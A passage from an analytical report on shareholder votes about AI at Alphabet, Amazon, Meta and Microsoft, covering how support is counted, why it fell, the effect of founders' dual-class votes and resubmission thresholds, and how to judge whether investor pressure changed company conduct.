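| Customers and surveillance | Amazon | Report on how it vets customers who might misuse its technology | 16.8% (May 2024) |
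| Customers and surveillance | Microsoft | Report on data centers in countries with poor human rights records | 32.0% (Dec 2024), 27.5% (Dec 2025) |
| Customers and surveillance | Microsoft (60 investors) | Report on whether its checks stop customers using AI and cloud services to violate human rights | 26.3% (Dec 2025) |
| Customers and surveillance | Microsoft | Report on the risks of weapons development | 15.3% (Dec 2024) |
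| Customers and surveillance | Alphabet (Zevin Asset Management) | Report on gaps in how it governs users' and cloud customers' data | 6.0% (June 2026) |
| Energy and water | Amazon | Report on how data centers affect its climate commitments | 20.1% (May 2025), 18.4% (May 2026) |
| Energy and water | Alphabet (Trillium) | The same | 8.2% (June 2025), 7.4% (June 2026) |
| Energy and water | Meta | The same | 6.9% (May 2026) |
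| Energy and water | Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 9.7% (Dec 2024), 8.8% (Dec 2025) |
| Energy and water | Alphabet (Inspire Investing) | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% (June 2026) |
| Censorship | Microsoft | Report on the risks of censorship in generative AI | 0.7% (Dec 2025) |

The results of Microsoft's last two meetings come from its *Form 8-K* (2024) and the final count on its website (Microsoft, 2025). Amazon's 2026 results come from its *Form 8-K* (2026). *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) lists the votes from Alphabet's own filing, along with each proponent and the board's reply. Most of the other figures come from Glass Lewis. Three older results come from a database kept by PRI, an investor network: *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*, *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM,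 INC* and *Report on Customer Due Diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC*.

Child safety is not in the table because it has mostly come up as a social media problem. Meta's 2025 ballot included one proposal on child safety and others on deepfakes and AI data, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*.

### How the percentages are counted

A company has to publish its vote counts on Form 8-K within four business days of the meeting. The form lists the votes for, votes against, abstentions and broker non-votes on each proposal. The table shows votes for as a share of all votes for and against, excluding abstentions and broker non-votes.

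Alphabet counts abstentions in the total when it calculates the percentage of support. Its 2026 proposal on training data won 1.511 billion votes, with 10.807 billion against and about 52 million abstentions. That is 12.21 per cent support with abstentions included and 12.27 per cent without them. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares one year's result from Alphabet with another year's from Glass Lewis might see a small rise or fall that never happened.

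Whether abstentions are included in the total matters most when many investors abstain. Holders of 217 million shares abstained on Microsoft's 2024 proposal about training data, and including those shares would reduce support from 36.2 to 34.7 per cent.

Broker non-votes are shares whose owners never told their broker how to vote. Brokers may vote such shares on routine matters like the choice of auditor, but not on shareholder proposals, so neither method counts them. Other shareholders don't take part. Microsoft had 7.43 billion shares entitled to vote in 2024, and holders of 1.80 billion backed the proposal on training data. Holders of about 24 per cent of all shares therefore supported the most popular AI proposal in the table, and holders of only 43 per cent opposed it.

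Amazon reports that the proposal for an AI advisory council at the company won 49,093 votes, against 7.89 billion. That is 0.0006 per cent support, which Glass Lewis rounded up to 0.001 per cent.

The proposal was not on the proxy card, which explains the result. A warehouse worker presented it at the meeting, according to Barchart, after nearly all other shareholders had voted by proxy. The votes for, against and abstaining totaled 7,888,359,364, the same as for each of the other shareholder proposals at that meeting. Amazon's managers therefore almost certainly used the proxies they held to vote against the council on behalf of shareholders who had never been asked about it.

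Glass Lewis cites this result, along with the low vote for Alphabet's audit committee proposal, as a sign that investors are "applying a sophisticated analysis" to AI governance. That may be true of Alphabet's investors, but hardly any of Amazon's had the chance to do such an analysis.

### Did anyone ask about safety frameworks?

Four of the ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot were explicitly about AI. They concerned water, the audit committee, misinformation and training data. None of the requests mentioned Google DeepMind's framework, dangerous capabilities or what the company should do if a model failed a test.

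The audit committee proposal came closest to requiring directors to check whether Google was following its framework. It would have made a particular group of directors responsible for overseeing AI, and they might then have checked, although the proposal didn't require them to. Alphabet's board replied that it already had enough technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once during the rest of the year.

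The argument for the 2023 misinformation proposal at Microsoft was broader than its request. Arjuna Capital (2023), the investment firm that led the proposal, cited an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was a little bit scared of AI. It also reported employees' concern that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to tie its AI principles to the design of its products. Raising that concern comes very close to asking whether Microsoft was keeping a promise, but shareholders voted on the request for an annual report on misinformation, including "the effectiveness of such efforts" to remedy the harm.

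Open MIC, a nonprofit that refiled the proposal in 2024, complained that AI companies were "relying only on internal principles and protocols". But the proposal asked Microsoft for a report on misinformation, not on whether those protocols worked. Microsoft could have answered it in full without discussing biological weapons or loss of control.

In 2024, Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal for a board committee on AI and human rights, one of 14 outside proposals that failed that day, according to GeekWire. Another proposal at Amazon, listed by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), was for an independent assessment of how well the board oversees AI's human rights risks. Because the proposed committee would have focused on human rights, it might never have looked at a test for dangerous capabilities.

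Amazon left a proposal on "responsible AI" off the ballot for its 2026 meeting, along with others on immigration and union rights. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, then urged shareholders to vote against four directors who were current or former members of the governance committee (Westcott, 2026). Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, written for Alliance Advisors, a firm that helps companies solicit shareholders' votes, reports that 90 to 94 per cent of votes were "against" these directors. This must be a mistake, because Amazon's filing shows that every director won at least 90 per cent support.

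Since the protest covered three excluded proposals at once, nobody can tell how many of the votes against the directors were about AI.

The low votes in the table are therefore poor evidence that investors don't care whether companies keep their safety commitments, because investors have not been asked to vote on that. The filing rules probably don't fully explain this, since small shareholders can meet them and a request for a report on compliance with a published framework would have had a fair chance of reaching the ballot. Who files the proposals may matter more. The proponents at these companies are mostly religious orders, ethical investment firms, pension funds and conservative campaign groups, and they have brought to AI their existing concerns about human rights, climate change, privacy and censorship. Groups that worry about catastrophic risk have apparently put their efforts elsewhere.

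### Why support fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. These averages don't include Microsoft.

The second fall came mostly from a change in what was on the ballot. The table's ten 2026 results from the three companies average 7.6 per cent, or 8.4 per cent without the vote on an advisory council at Amazon. Alphabet's shareholders also voted on two unpopular requests, about water and the audit committee, that were not on the 2025 ballot.

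Proposals resubmitted in 2026 won about as much support as they had in 2025. Support for those on training data barely changed at Alphabet or Meta. Westcott calculates that support for the proposals on data centers and climate averaged 10.5 per cent across the three companies in 2025 and 10.9 per cent in 2026. These results show little sign that investors lost interest in AI between the two years.

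The first fall is much larger, and the mix of proposals can't fully explain it. Microsoft's shareholders voted on training data in December 2024 and December 2025. PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* and *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* show that the wording was nearly the same both times, yet support fell from 36.2 to 13.4 per cent. Support for the other repeated proposals at Microsoft fell much less, by less than five points for the one on data centers abroad and about one point for the one on oil and gas.

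Support for AI proposals may have fallen partly because of the advice investors receive. Large funds vote at thousands of meetings a year, and many buy recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. ISS backed 43 per cent of environmental and social proposals in 2024, 10 per cent in 2025 and 13 per cent in 2026, according to Westcott. Support for AI proposals also dropped sharply in 2025.

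Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that, across about 3,000 US companies, social proposals won average support of 34 per cent when ISS backed them and 10 per cent when it didn't. If ISS's advice caused the whole 24-point gap, a drop in its backing from 43 per cent of proposals to 10 per cent would lower average support by about eight points. Average support for AI proposals fell by more than that, by nearly 12 points.

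This estimate is probably too high. Cooley, a law firm, points out that the gap is only a correlation, and ISS presumably tends to back proposals that investors would have liked anyway. The effect is also smaller at Alphabet and Meta because no adviser influences the founders' votes. So ISS's advice could account for much of the fall, but probably not all of it.

A change in ISS's recommendation would be about the right size to explain the 23-point fall in support at Microsoft, but that explanation fits awkwardly with its other recommendations. ISS backed the same request at Alphabet and Meta in mid-2026, only months after the second Microsoft vote, so it had not turned against the subject. It may have decided that Microsoft was now disclosing enough.

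Support for the proposal on training data may also have fallen because large fund managers changed their votes. The proposal lost 1.12 billion votes between the two meetings, or about 15 per cent of all Microsoft's shares. BlackRock and Vanguard each own more than 7 per cent of the company, so two or three of the biggest holders could have caused the whole fall.

However, the largest asset managers had mostly stopped supporting environmental and social proposals before average support fell. BlackRock backed about 4 per cent of them in the year to June 2024, and Vanguard backed none at US companies in the 2024 proxy season. Both therefore had little support left to withdraw, unless they had made an exception for proposals on training data.

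Anyone can check how US funds voted, because they must list every vote they cast on Form N-PX, which they file with the SEC by the end of August for the year to 30 June. Microsoft's December 2024 vote is in the 2025 filings, and its December 2025 vote is in the 2026 filings. Comparing how a few large funds voted on this proposal would show more about the cause than any average.

Wording explains some of the differences between votes at a single meeting, but not the fall in support over time. Glass Lewis argues that investors dislike proposals that tell the board how to organize itself. Alphabet's 2026 results are consistent with that. The request to rewrite the audit committee's charter won 3.7 per cent, while the requests for reports on misinformation and training data won 9.3 and 12.3 per cent. But the water proposal, which also asked only for a report, won 1.5 per cent. At Microsoft, support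 fell sharply though the wording hardly changed. Westcott found that proponents across the market used less prescriptive wording in 2026, which should have raised support.

It seems most likely that ISS's retreat caused much of the decline in support in 2025, and that a weaker set of proposals caused most of the further decline in 2026. Before 2026 the three companies together had fewer than ten AI proposals a year, so one unusually popular or unpopular request could move the average by a point or more. The results of repeated proposals are therefore more reliable than the averages.

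### Why investors vote no

The most common argument against an AI proposal is that the company already does what is proposed. Alphabet's board made some version of this argument against all six Alphabet proposals in the table for 2026. It said that the company's AI principles already reduced the risk of misinformation, that its governance frameworks covered training data, and that its environmental reports covered energy and water.

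An investor who believes this has a good reason to vote no, even if they think the subject is important. Reports take time and money, and a second one on the same subject may add nothing. Many investors also think directors know the company better than they do. Glass Lewis expects investors to let boards decide how to organize oversight of AI unless the proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also says audit committees may already have too much to do, which is a fair objection to giving Alphabet's audit committee more work.

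Supporters reply that a policy is not evidence that anyone follows it. For this reason, Anima, an Italian fund manager, backed a proposal on how Amazon's customers use its technology. Anima accepted that Amazon had given customers guidelines, but thought shareholders would benefit from an independent report on whether the company's checks worked, according to PRI's *Shareholder Proposal Requesting a Report on Customer Use of Certain Technologies*.

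The supporters have the stronger argument where outsiders can't see the results. Alphabet's investors can read its environmental reports and judge whether another is necessary, but they can't see how Google decides what data to train on, so they learn little from the board's assurance that it has a framework. They would have the same problem with a proposal about safety tests.

Some investors vote no because they distrust the proponent. Cooley found that proposals from critics of environmental and social investing averaged 5 per cent support across the market. The request about censorship in Microsoft's generative AI did even worse, with about 36 million votes. The next least popular AI proposal at that meeting, on oil and gas, received 448 million, so most investors who backed an AI proposal that day did not support the censorship one.

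The conservative National Legal and Policy Center's request about training data won the most votes of any AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026, and ISS backed it at both Alphabet and Meta. At Alphabet, ISS opposed proposals from investors on the left about misinformation, data privacy and the audit committee. Westcott suggests that conservative proposals on AI data do well because they also appeal to mainstream investors.

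Another likely reason is that the subject has an obvious connection with money. Authors, publishers and artists have sued AI developers over training data, and an investor can worry about the cost without sharing the group's politics. For the same reason, a proposal requesting a report on the legal and financial risks of failing to follow a safety framework would probably win more votes than one about risks to humanity, even if the proponent cared mainly about the latter.

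### Microsoft's human rights proposal

A 2025 proposal at Microsoft came closest to testing a company's promises. Microsoft has procedures, known as human rights due diligence, that are meant to stop customers from misusing its products. The proposal asked the board to report on how effective these procedures were at "preventing, identifying, and addressing customer misuse" of Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. It covered misuse that violated human rights or international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

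The shareholders asked Microsoft whether an existing process worked, without asking it to adopt a new policy or drop a customer. Shareholders could use almost the same wording in a proposal on safety frameworks, to ask how effective a company's framework had been at identifying and addressing dangerous capabilities.

On 5 December 2025, holders of 1.34 billion shares voted for the proposal and holders of 3.74 billion voted against it. It received 26.34 per cent of the vote, or 25.8 per cent if abstentions are counted. The 60 investors who filed it owned about $80 million of stock in total. The shares voted in favor were worth several hundred billion dollars, so nearly all of the support came from investors who had not filed it.

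At the same meeting, an individual shareholder proposed a report on Microsoft's data centers in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, according to GeekWire. This proposal received slightly more support, with 27.48 per cent of the vote. The two results suggest that a well-drafted request about human rights can win about a quarter of the votes at Microsoft. Microsoft has no founder with extra votes, which makes its results easier to interpret than Alphabet's or Meta's.

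The proponents' main argument is that Microsoft's checks failed in practice. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which is campaigning for the 2026 version of the proposal, points to the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. It says Microsoft's first review missed this, and that a second review found it only after journalists reported it. In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of the second review, which the group criticizes for not explaining the methods or giving specific findings. The group also raises concerns about other Microsoft customers, including the US immigration service and customers in China and Saudi Arabia.

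The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an affiliated investment adviser, opposed the proposal. They described it as aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and as a call for human rights checks specific to one conflict (ADL, 2025). JLens welcomed the 2025 result. Microsoft's board also recommended a vote against the proposal.

The proponents are right that the request covers all customers and doesn't single out a country. But much of their evidence concerns Israel, and an investor could reasonably expect the campaign around any report to focus on Israel too. Some Jewish investors support the proposal, however. Members of the Jewish Investor Network have joined the 2026 filing, saying that companies have a responsibility not to contribute to human rights abuses.

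This dispute makes the result harder to use as a measure of shareholders' views on AI safety. Some shareholders may have voted yes because they want better evidence that Microsoft's policies work, and others because they object to a particular customer. The no votes are just as mixed. A proposal on safety frameworks would avoid the argument over Israel, but it would also lose any votes that argument attracted.

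The new vote is due on 8 December 2026. The lead filer is an order of Catholic nuns, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, and 55 other shareholders have joined it. Together they hold more than $300 million of stock, almost four times as much as the previous year's filers. That is about 0.01 per cent of the company, so the increase has little direct effect on the vote count, but it may mean that larger investors have become willing to co-file the proposal.

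Since the last vote, ISS has also changed its policy from generally supporting human rights proposals to considering each one separately, although Westcott thinks the new policy only describes what ISS was already doing. If shareholder support falls, a change in ISS's recommendation is the first explanation to check.

Microsoft has to publish the count by 14 December. The figure comparable with 26.34 per cent is the votes for divided by the total votes for and against. At last year's turnout, each percentage point represents about 51 million shares, and a single asset manager with 7 per cent of the company could move the result by around ten points. A change of two or three points would therefore be weak evidence of what Microsoft's shareholders as a whole think of its human rights checks.

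## Correcting the vote for founders' extra shares

More than three-quarters of the votes against the 2026 proposal on AI training data at Alphabet probably came from shares that the public can't buy. Counting those shares, shareholders seemed to reject the proposal by about seven to one. A reader has to exclude those votes to see what other shareholders thought, and the same is true at Meta.

### Who controls the votes

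Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none. Anyone can buy Class A or Class C on the stock market, but Class B belongs almost entirely to the founders and other insiders.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 5.82 billion Class A shares, 836 million Class B and 5.46 billion Class C on 6 April 2026, the date that determined who could vote. Class B therefore made up 7 per cent of the shares but carried 59 per cent of the votes. Larry Page had 27.4 per cent of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3 per cent. Together they can defeat any proposal, but neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about an AI proposal, the other shareholders could decide the result.

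Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so it can issue any number of them without diluting the founders' votes. At the 2026 meeting, shareholders approved another 200 million for staff pay.

Meta has only two classes, with one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B. Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of Class B and about 61 per cent of the votes, so he doesn't need anyone's agreement to win a shareholder vote. Glass Lewis notes that the founders of both companies own less than 20 per cent of the economic value. Neither company's share structure has an expiry date.

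Certified support at Microsoft and Amazon needs no correction because both companies give every common share one vote. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owned a little under a tenth of the company in 2025, which made him influential, but the other shareholders could easily outvote him.

### How to estimate outside support

Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes its results by share class. The usual way round this is to assume that every Class B share voted as the board recommended. Boards nearly always oppose shareholder proposals, so the reader subtracts the Class B votes from the votes against:

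outside support = votes for ÷ (all votes cast − Class B votes)

For Alphabet's 2026 proposal on training data, the calculation goes like this:

1. Multiply the 835.8 million Class B shares by ten, which gives 8,358 million votes.
2. Subtract them from the 12,370 million votes cast, including abstentions. This leaves 4,012 million.
3. Divide the 1,511 million votes in favor by 4,012 million. The answer is 37.7 per cent.

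Certified support on the same basis was 12.2 per cent. Leaving abstentions out raises outside support slightly, to 38.2 per cent.

The share counts come from Alphabet's proxy statement, and the vote counts come from its June 8-K, as *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* reproduces them. The assumption about how the founders voted is harder to check, because Alphabet keeps individual votes confidential. Of the 14,181 million votes shareholders could have cast, 10,807 million went against the proposal. The other 3,374 million were cast in favor, recorded as abstentions or not cast. Page had 3,891 million votes and Brin 3,589 million, both more than that remainder, so each must have cast at least some votes against the proposal, and presumably cast all of them that way.

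The rest of Class B is less certain. Alphabet's directors and officers, including the founders, held 92.2 per cent of it. The other 65 million shares carry 654 million votes, and no outside holder owns more than 5 per cent of the class (Alphabet would have had to name them). The result for Class A depends on what these holders did:

| What the other Class B holders did | Support among Class A votes |
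|---|---|
| Voted against | 37.7% |
| Did not vote | 32.4% |
| Voted in favor | 21.3% |

The usual estimate is therefore the highest possible figure. The lowest is unlikely because every remaining Class B holder would have had to vote against the board on a proposal from a conservative campaign group. Outside shareholders probably cast about a third of their votes, or slightly more, for the proposal.

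The uncertainty matters more when a result is close to half. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that most outside votes opposed the company's executive pay, because support falls from 80.75 to 40.7 per cent after the correction. If the other Class B holders didn't vote, support was 49 per cent, and if they voted against the pay plan, 57 per cent of Class A votes supported it. The claim might be right, but it depends on how this small group voted, which nobody can observe.

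The estimate for Meta is more reliable because it does not require guessing how many Class B shares voted. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 342.3 million present at the meeting. Shareholders cast 4,969 million votes on the training data proposal. Without the 3,423 million Class B votes, 1,546 million remain, and 504 million of these were in favor. Outside support was therefore 32.6 per cent.

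In *Meta AGM Results* (2026), the governance blogger Mr. CorpGov instead removed only Zuckerberg's votes, ignored abstentions, and got 32.9 per cent. The results are close because the other Class B holders had only about 4 million votes between them.

Meta could make these estimates unnecessary by publishing its voting results by share class, as shareholders have asked it to. An earlier request won 17.13 per cent, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*, and the 2026 version won 20.1 per cent. Glass Lewis describes the 2026 result as near-majority support among outside shareholders, but by Meta's own counts it was about 65 per cent. Meta's board replied in the *Proxy Statement* (2026) that the company's existing disclosures about share ownership were transparent enough. Meta has to count the votes anyway, so publishing them by class would cost very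 little.

### Which results would change

The table applies the correction to the proposals on AI and voting rights at both companies' 2026 meetings. Both columns include abstentions, so some certified figures are 0.1 percentage points lower than those given earlier.

| Company | Request | Certified support | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI training data | 12.2% | 37.7% |
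| Alphabet | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on data centers and climate goals | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on user and cloud data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight in audit committee charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | One vote per share | 26.4% | 84.9% |
| Meta | Publish votes by share class | 20.1% | 64.6% |
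| Meta | Report on AI training data | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Meta | Report on climate commitments | 6.9% | 22.2% |
| Meta | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.2% |

Outside support is roughly three times certified support at both companies. If every outside vote had been in favor of a proposal in 2026, certified support would have been only 32 per cent at Alphabet and 31 per cent at Meta. Those ceilings are a better benchmark for certified results than 100 per cent.

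At Alphabet, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an ethical investment firm, asked the board to move to equal voting by phasing out the extra votes on Class B shares, ideally within seven years. Certified support has hardly moved, from 30.7 per cent in 2023, calculated from the counts in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), to 30.6 per cent in 2025 and 31.1 per cent in 2026. Yet nearly all the outside shareholders who vote seem to agree with the proposal. Excluding the founders' votes, support could be as high as 95.9 per cent. Even if all the other Class B holders voted for it, about 80 per cent of Class A votes were also in favor.

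No AI proposal at Alphabet or Meta would have passed. Alphabet's most popular one reached 37.7 per cent on the most favorable assumption, and its audit committee proposal, which came closest to safety oversight, reached 11.5 per cent.

If every share had one vote, Page and Brin would still have one for each of their Class B shares, so taking out Class B altogether gives a slightly different result. With one vote per Class B share, all cast against both proposals, the proposal for equal voting would have won 79 per cent of the votes of the two voting classes, and the one on training data 31 per cent. NorthStar's plan would also give a vote for the first time to Class C holders, who own 45 per cent of Alphabet's shares, and nobody knows how they would vote.

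The correction also changes how the companies compare. The request about data centers and climate goals won 18.4 per cent of the vote at Amazon in 2026, more than twice its share at Alphabet or Meta. After the correction, it was probably slightly more popular at Alphabet and Meta than at Amazon. The ten results from 2026 in the earlier table of AI votes averaged 7.6 per cent across the three companies, or nearly 20 per cent with the founders' votes removed.

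The gap is in the same direction but larger for the request about training data, which won only 13.4 per cent at Microsoft and 10.8 per cent at Amazon in 2025, well below the outside support at Alphabet and Meta in 2026. The recommendation from the proxy adviser ISS probably helped at Alphabet and Meta. Large funds may also be more willing to vote yes when they know that the founders will defeat the proposal, since a protest vote then carries no risk. If so, outside support overstates the support the proposal would get from them if it could pass. Some outside investors, however, may not bother to vote. If all of Alphabet's Class B shares were voted, holders of about 31 per cent of its Class A shares cast no vote on the proposal.

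Founder control makes the defeats at Alphabet and Meta look much heavier, but the proposals would have lost without it, as they do at Microsoft and Amazon. About two-thirds of the votes not controlled by Zuckerberg went against an AI proposal at Meta, so his control alone doesn't explain its failure.

### Founders' votes and the right to try again

The founders' votes also make it harder to resubmit a defeated proposal for a second or third vote. The company counts them when it checks the proposal against the resubmission thresholds described earlier, so outside support has to be far higher than the thresholds suggest. The table shows how much outside support a proposal would have needed at 2026 turnout, excluding abstentions.

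| Earlier votes on the subject | Certified support needed | Outside support needed at Alphabet | Outside support needed at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Two | 15% | 47% | 49% |
| Three or more | 25% | 78% | 81% |

Shareholders of both companies have voted twice on the training data proposal. In 2026 it missed the 15 per cent threshold by about 337 million votes at Alphabet and 239 million at Meta. Without the Class B votes, it would have cleared the 25 per cent threshold at both.

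*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* wrongly reports that all three proposals that Alphabet's shareholders voted on in both 2025 and 2026 can return in 2027. It applies the 15 per cent threshold only after a third vote, but the threshold applies after the second. The proposal for equal voting has enough support to return, but Alphabet can now exclude the proposal on training data and the one on data centers and climate until 2030.

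The founders' votes became more important in 2020, when the SEC raised the resubmission thresholds from 3, 6 and 10 per cent. The training data proposal would have met all three old thresholds at both companies. Critics of the old thresholds complained that shareholders could have to reconsider a proposal year after year even if 90 per cent or more of those voting opposed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SEC's September 2020 Rule Toughens Resubmission of Shareholder Proposals*. That complaint is reasonable at a company where each share has one vote, but at Alphabet the new rule can block a proposal that nearly half of the outside votes supported.

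The companies don't have to use this power. Alphabet rarely tries to exclude proposals and might print this one again. If the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, the thresholds will disappear, but shareholders will also lose their federal right to put proposals on the ballot.

### Does founder control help or hurt AI safety?

Critics of founder control argue that it lets directors ignore other shareholders' votes without risking their seats. If an advisory proposal on safety tests won 40 per cent of the vote at Microsoft, the directors would have some reason to act on it, because the same investors could oppose their re-election the following year. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so directors he supports would keep their seats even if other investors opposed them.

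John Elkann was re-elected to Meta's board in 2026 with 82.7 per cent of the vote, but without the Class B votes he would have had about 44 per cent. He had missed up to 30 per cent of the previous year's board and committee meetings, which may be why investors opposed him. The Class B votes could presumably also protect a director who ignored a failed safety test, if Zuckerberg approved.

The argument for founder control is that a founder can protect a company that does something expensive for safety. Suppose Google held back a model for six months and Alphabet's shares fell by 20 per cent. At a company without a controlling shareholder, a hedge fund might buy a small stake and campaign to replace the directors responsible. Microsoft faced a milder form of this pressure in 2013, when it offered a board seat to ValueAct, an investment firm that owned less than 1 per cent of its shares. A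 fund can't win such a campaign at Alphabet or Meta without the founders' support.

Alphabet's board defended its share structure by telling shareholders that it "insulates us from short-term pressures" and gave the company's AI work as an example of what this makes possible. Meta's board said that its structure lets it focus on the long term. Neither board claimed that the structure had helped it to delay a product or pay for a safety measure.

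Legal scholars have argued about founder control for years, though mostly with investors' returns in mind. Goshen and Hamdani, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), defend it because a founder may see value in a project that investors can't yet verify. If investors could intervene whenever they had doubts, they would sometimes stop the best projects. A warning that a model is dangerous can be just as hard for outsiders to verify, so the argument partly applies to safety decisions too. But the founder Goshen and Hamdani describe expects to make all the shareholders richer eventually, whereas shareholders may never get back the money that a safety delay costs them.

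Bebchuk and Kastiel reply in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the benefits of a founder's control tend to shrink with time while the costs grow. A founder's skills may go out of date, and founders who sell shares while keeping control bear less of the cost of their mistakes. Page's voting shares are 3.2 per cent of all Alphabet shares. If he owned no Class C stock (which the company's ownership table leaves out), a decision that cost Alphabet $10 billion would cost him about $320 million.

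A founder who bears 3.2 per cent of the cost can be either cautious or reckless about AI safety with other people's money. The choice depends on what the founder wants, and outside shareholders have no say in that.

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that the arrangement expire after perhaps ten or fifteen years unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend it. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, recommends seven years. Google went public in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so a seven-year limit would have ended founder control at both companies by 2019, before either made the safety commitments described here.

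Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), object that a fixed expiry date may suit one company and harm another. They also consider tying expiry to an event, such as the founder's departure. Such a rule would have made a difference at Alphabet, where Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but kept their votes.

The statistical evidence gives some support to expiry dates on founders' extra votes. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that companies with dual-class shares tended to have higher valuations than similar companies when they listed, but that the advantage faded over the following years. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported the same year that, seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent dual-class shares traded at a discount to those whose dual-class shares had expiry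 dates. Both studies measure what investors will pay for the shares, not safety. If investors value speed, a founder who slowed a company down for good reasons would look bad by this measure.

Little evidence exists about actual AI decisions, and none of it isolates the effect of founder control. The best example of costly caution is from October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, though it also lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Amazon and Microsoft, which have no controlling founder, stayed in. The contrast is consistent with founder control making it easier to turn down money, but protests by Google's employees against military work explain the decision at least as well, and no prominent investor seems to have demanded that Google bid.

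Google's response to ChatGPT suggests that the founders' voting control does not always protect caution. The company had kept its own chatbot from the public in 2022, partly because of the risk to its reputation. In January 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Page and Brin had joined meetings about how to respond to ChatGPT and that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing products. The founders had enough votes to protect a slower approach for as long as they liked, but they helped end it within weeks of a competitor's release. In a 2025 memo to staff working on Google's Gemini models, Brin complained that the company was building "nanny products" with too many filters.

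At Meta, founder control has clearly protected a decision to spend more on AI from impatient investors. In April 2024 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would increase its AI spending well before AI earned the company much money. The shares fell more than 10 per cent the next day, but Meta later raised its spending further. A founder could use the same freedom to pay for a long safety delay, but there seems to be no public case of Page, Brin or Zuckerberg doing so against shareholders' wishes.

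The safety frameworks don't show a clear pattern either. Only Meta's and Microsoft's cover development as well as deployment. If founder control made companies more cautious, we would expect Alphabet and Meta to promise more than Microsoft and Amazon. With only four companies, even a perfect match would have been weak evidence.

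## Judging whether shareholder pressure changed conduct

Shareholders have voted down every AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but a board can still adopt what a defeated proposal requested. It can also make a similar change for reasons of its own, and campaigners may then claim a victory they had nothing to do with. Shareholders deserve credit for a change if it meets four conditions:

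1. The change matches the request. If investors ask for a report and the company drops a customer, they got something other than what they asked for.
2. The decision came after the pressure. The date that counts is when the company decided, which may be months before it announced anything.
3. No stronger cause was present. Journalists, regulators, employees and customers often want the same thing at the same time.
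4. The change lasts. A board can give a committee a new duty one year and remove it a few years later.

Alphabet's 2020 meeting shows why the fourth condition matters. The ballot included proposals for a committee on human rights risks and for majority voting in director elections, according to Morningstar's *Human Rights on the Ballot at Google*. Both lost, but by the following spring the board had introduced majority voting and given its audit committee oversight of civil and human rights, as Alphabet (2021) told shareholders. The proposals may not have been the only cause, since Alphabet was also settling a derivative suit over sexual misconduct at about the same time. Majority voting is still in place, but Alphabet removed the human rights duty from the committee's charter in October 2025, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

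### Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee

That same month, Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee. In 2026 the board cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal to write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. The proposal cannot have prompted the committee's creation, because its sponsors criticized the October 2025 charter changes in their supporting statement and so must have written it after the committee existed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* is therefore wrong to suggest that the proposal led the company to act before the vote.

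The committee came from a derivative suit in which two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, Pennsylvania, claimed that Alphabet's directors had ignored more than a decade of warnings about anticompetitive conduct. The two sides agreed the main terms on 9 April 2025 and Alphabet's board approved them about a week later, according to Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). The board adopted the committee's charter on 22 October, the day Judge Rita Lin entered the final judgment reported in Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

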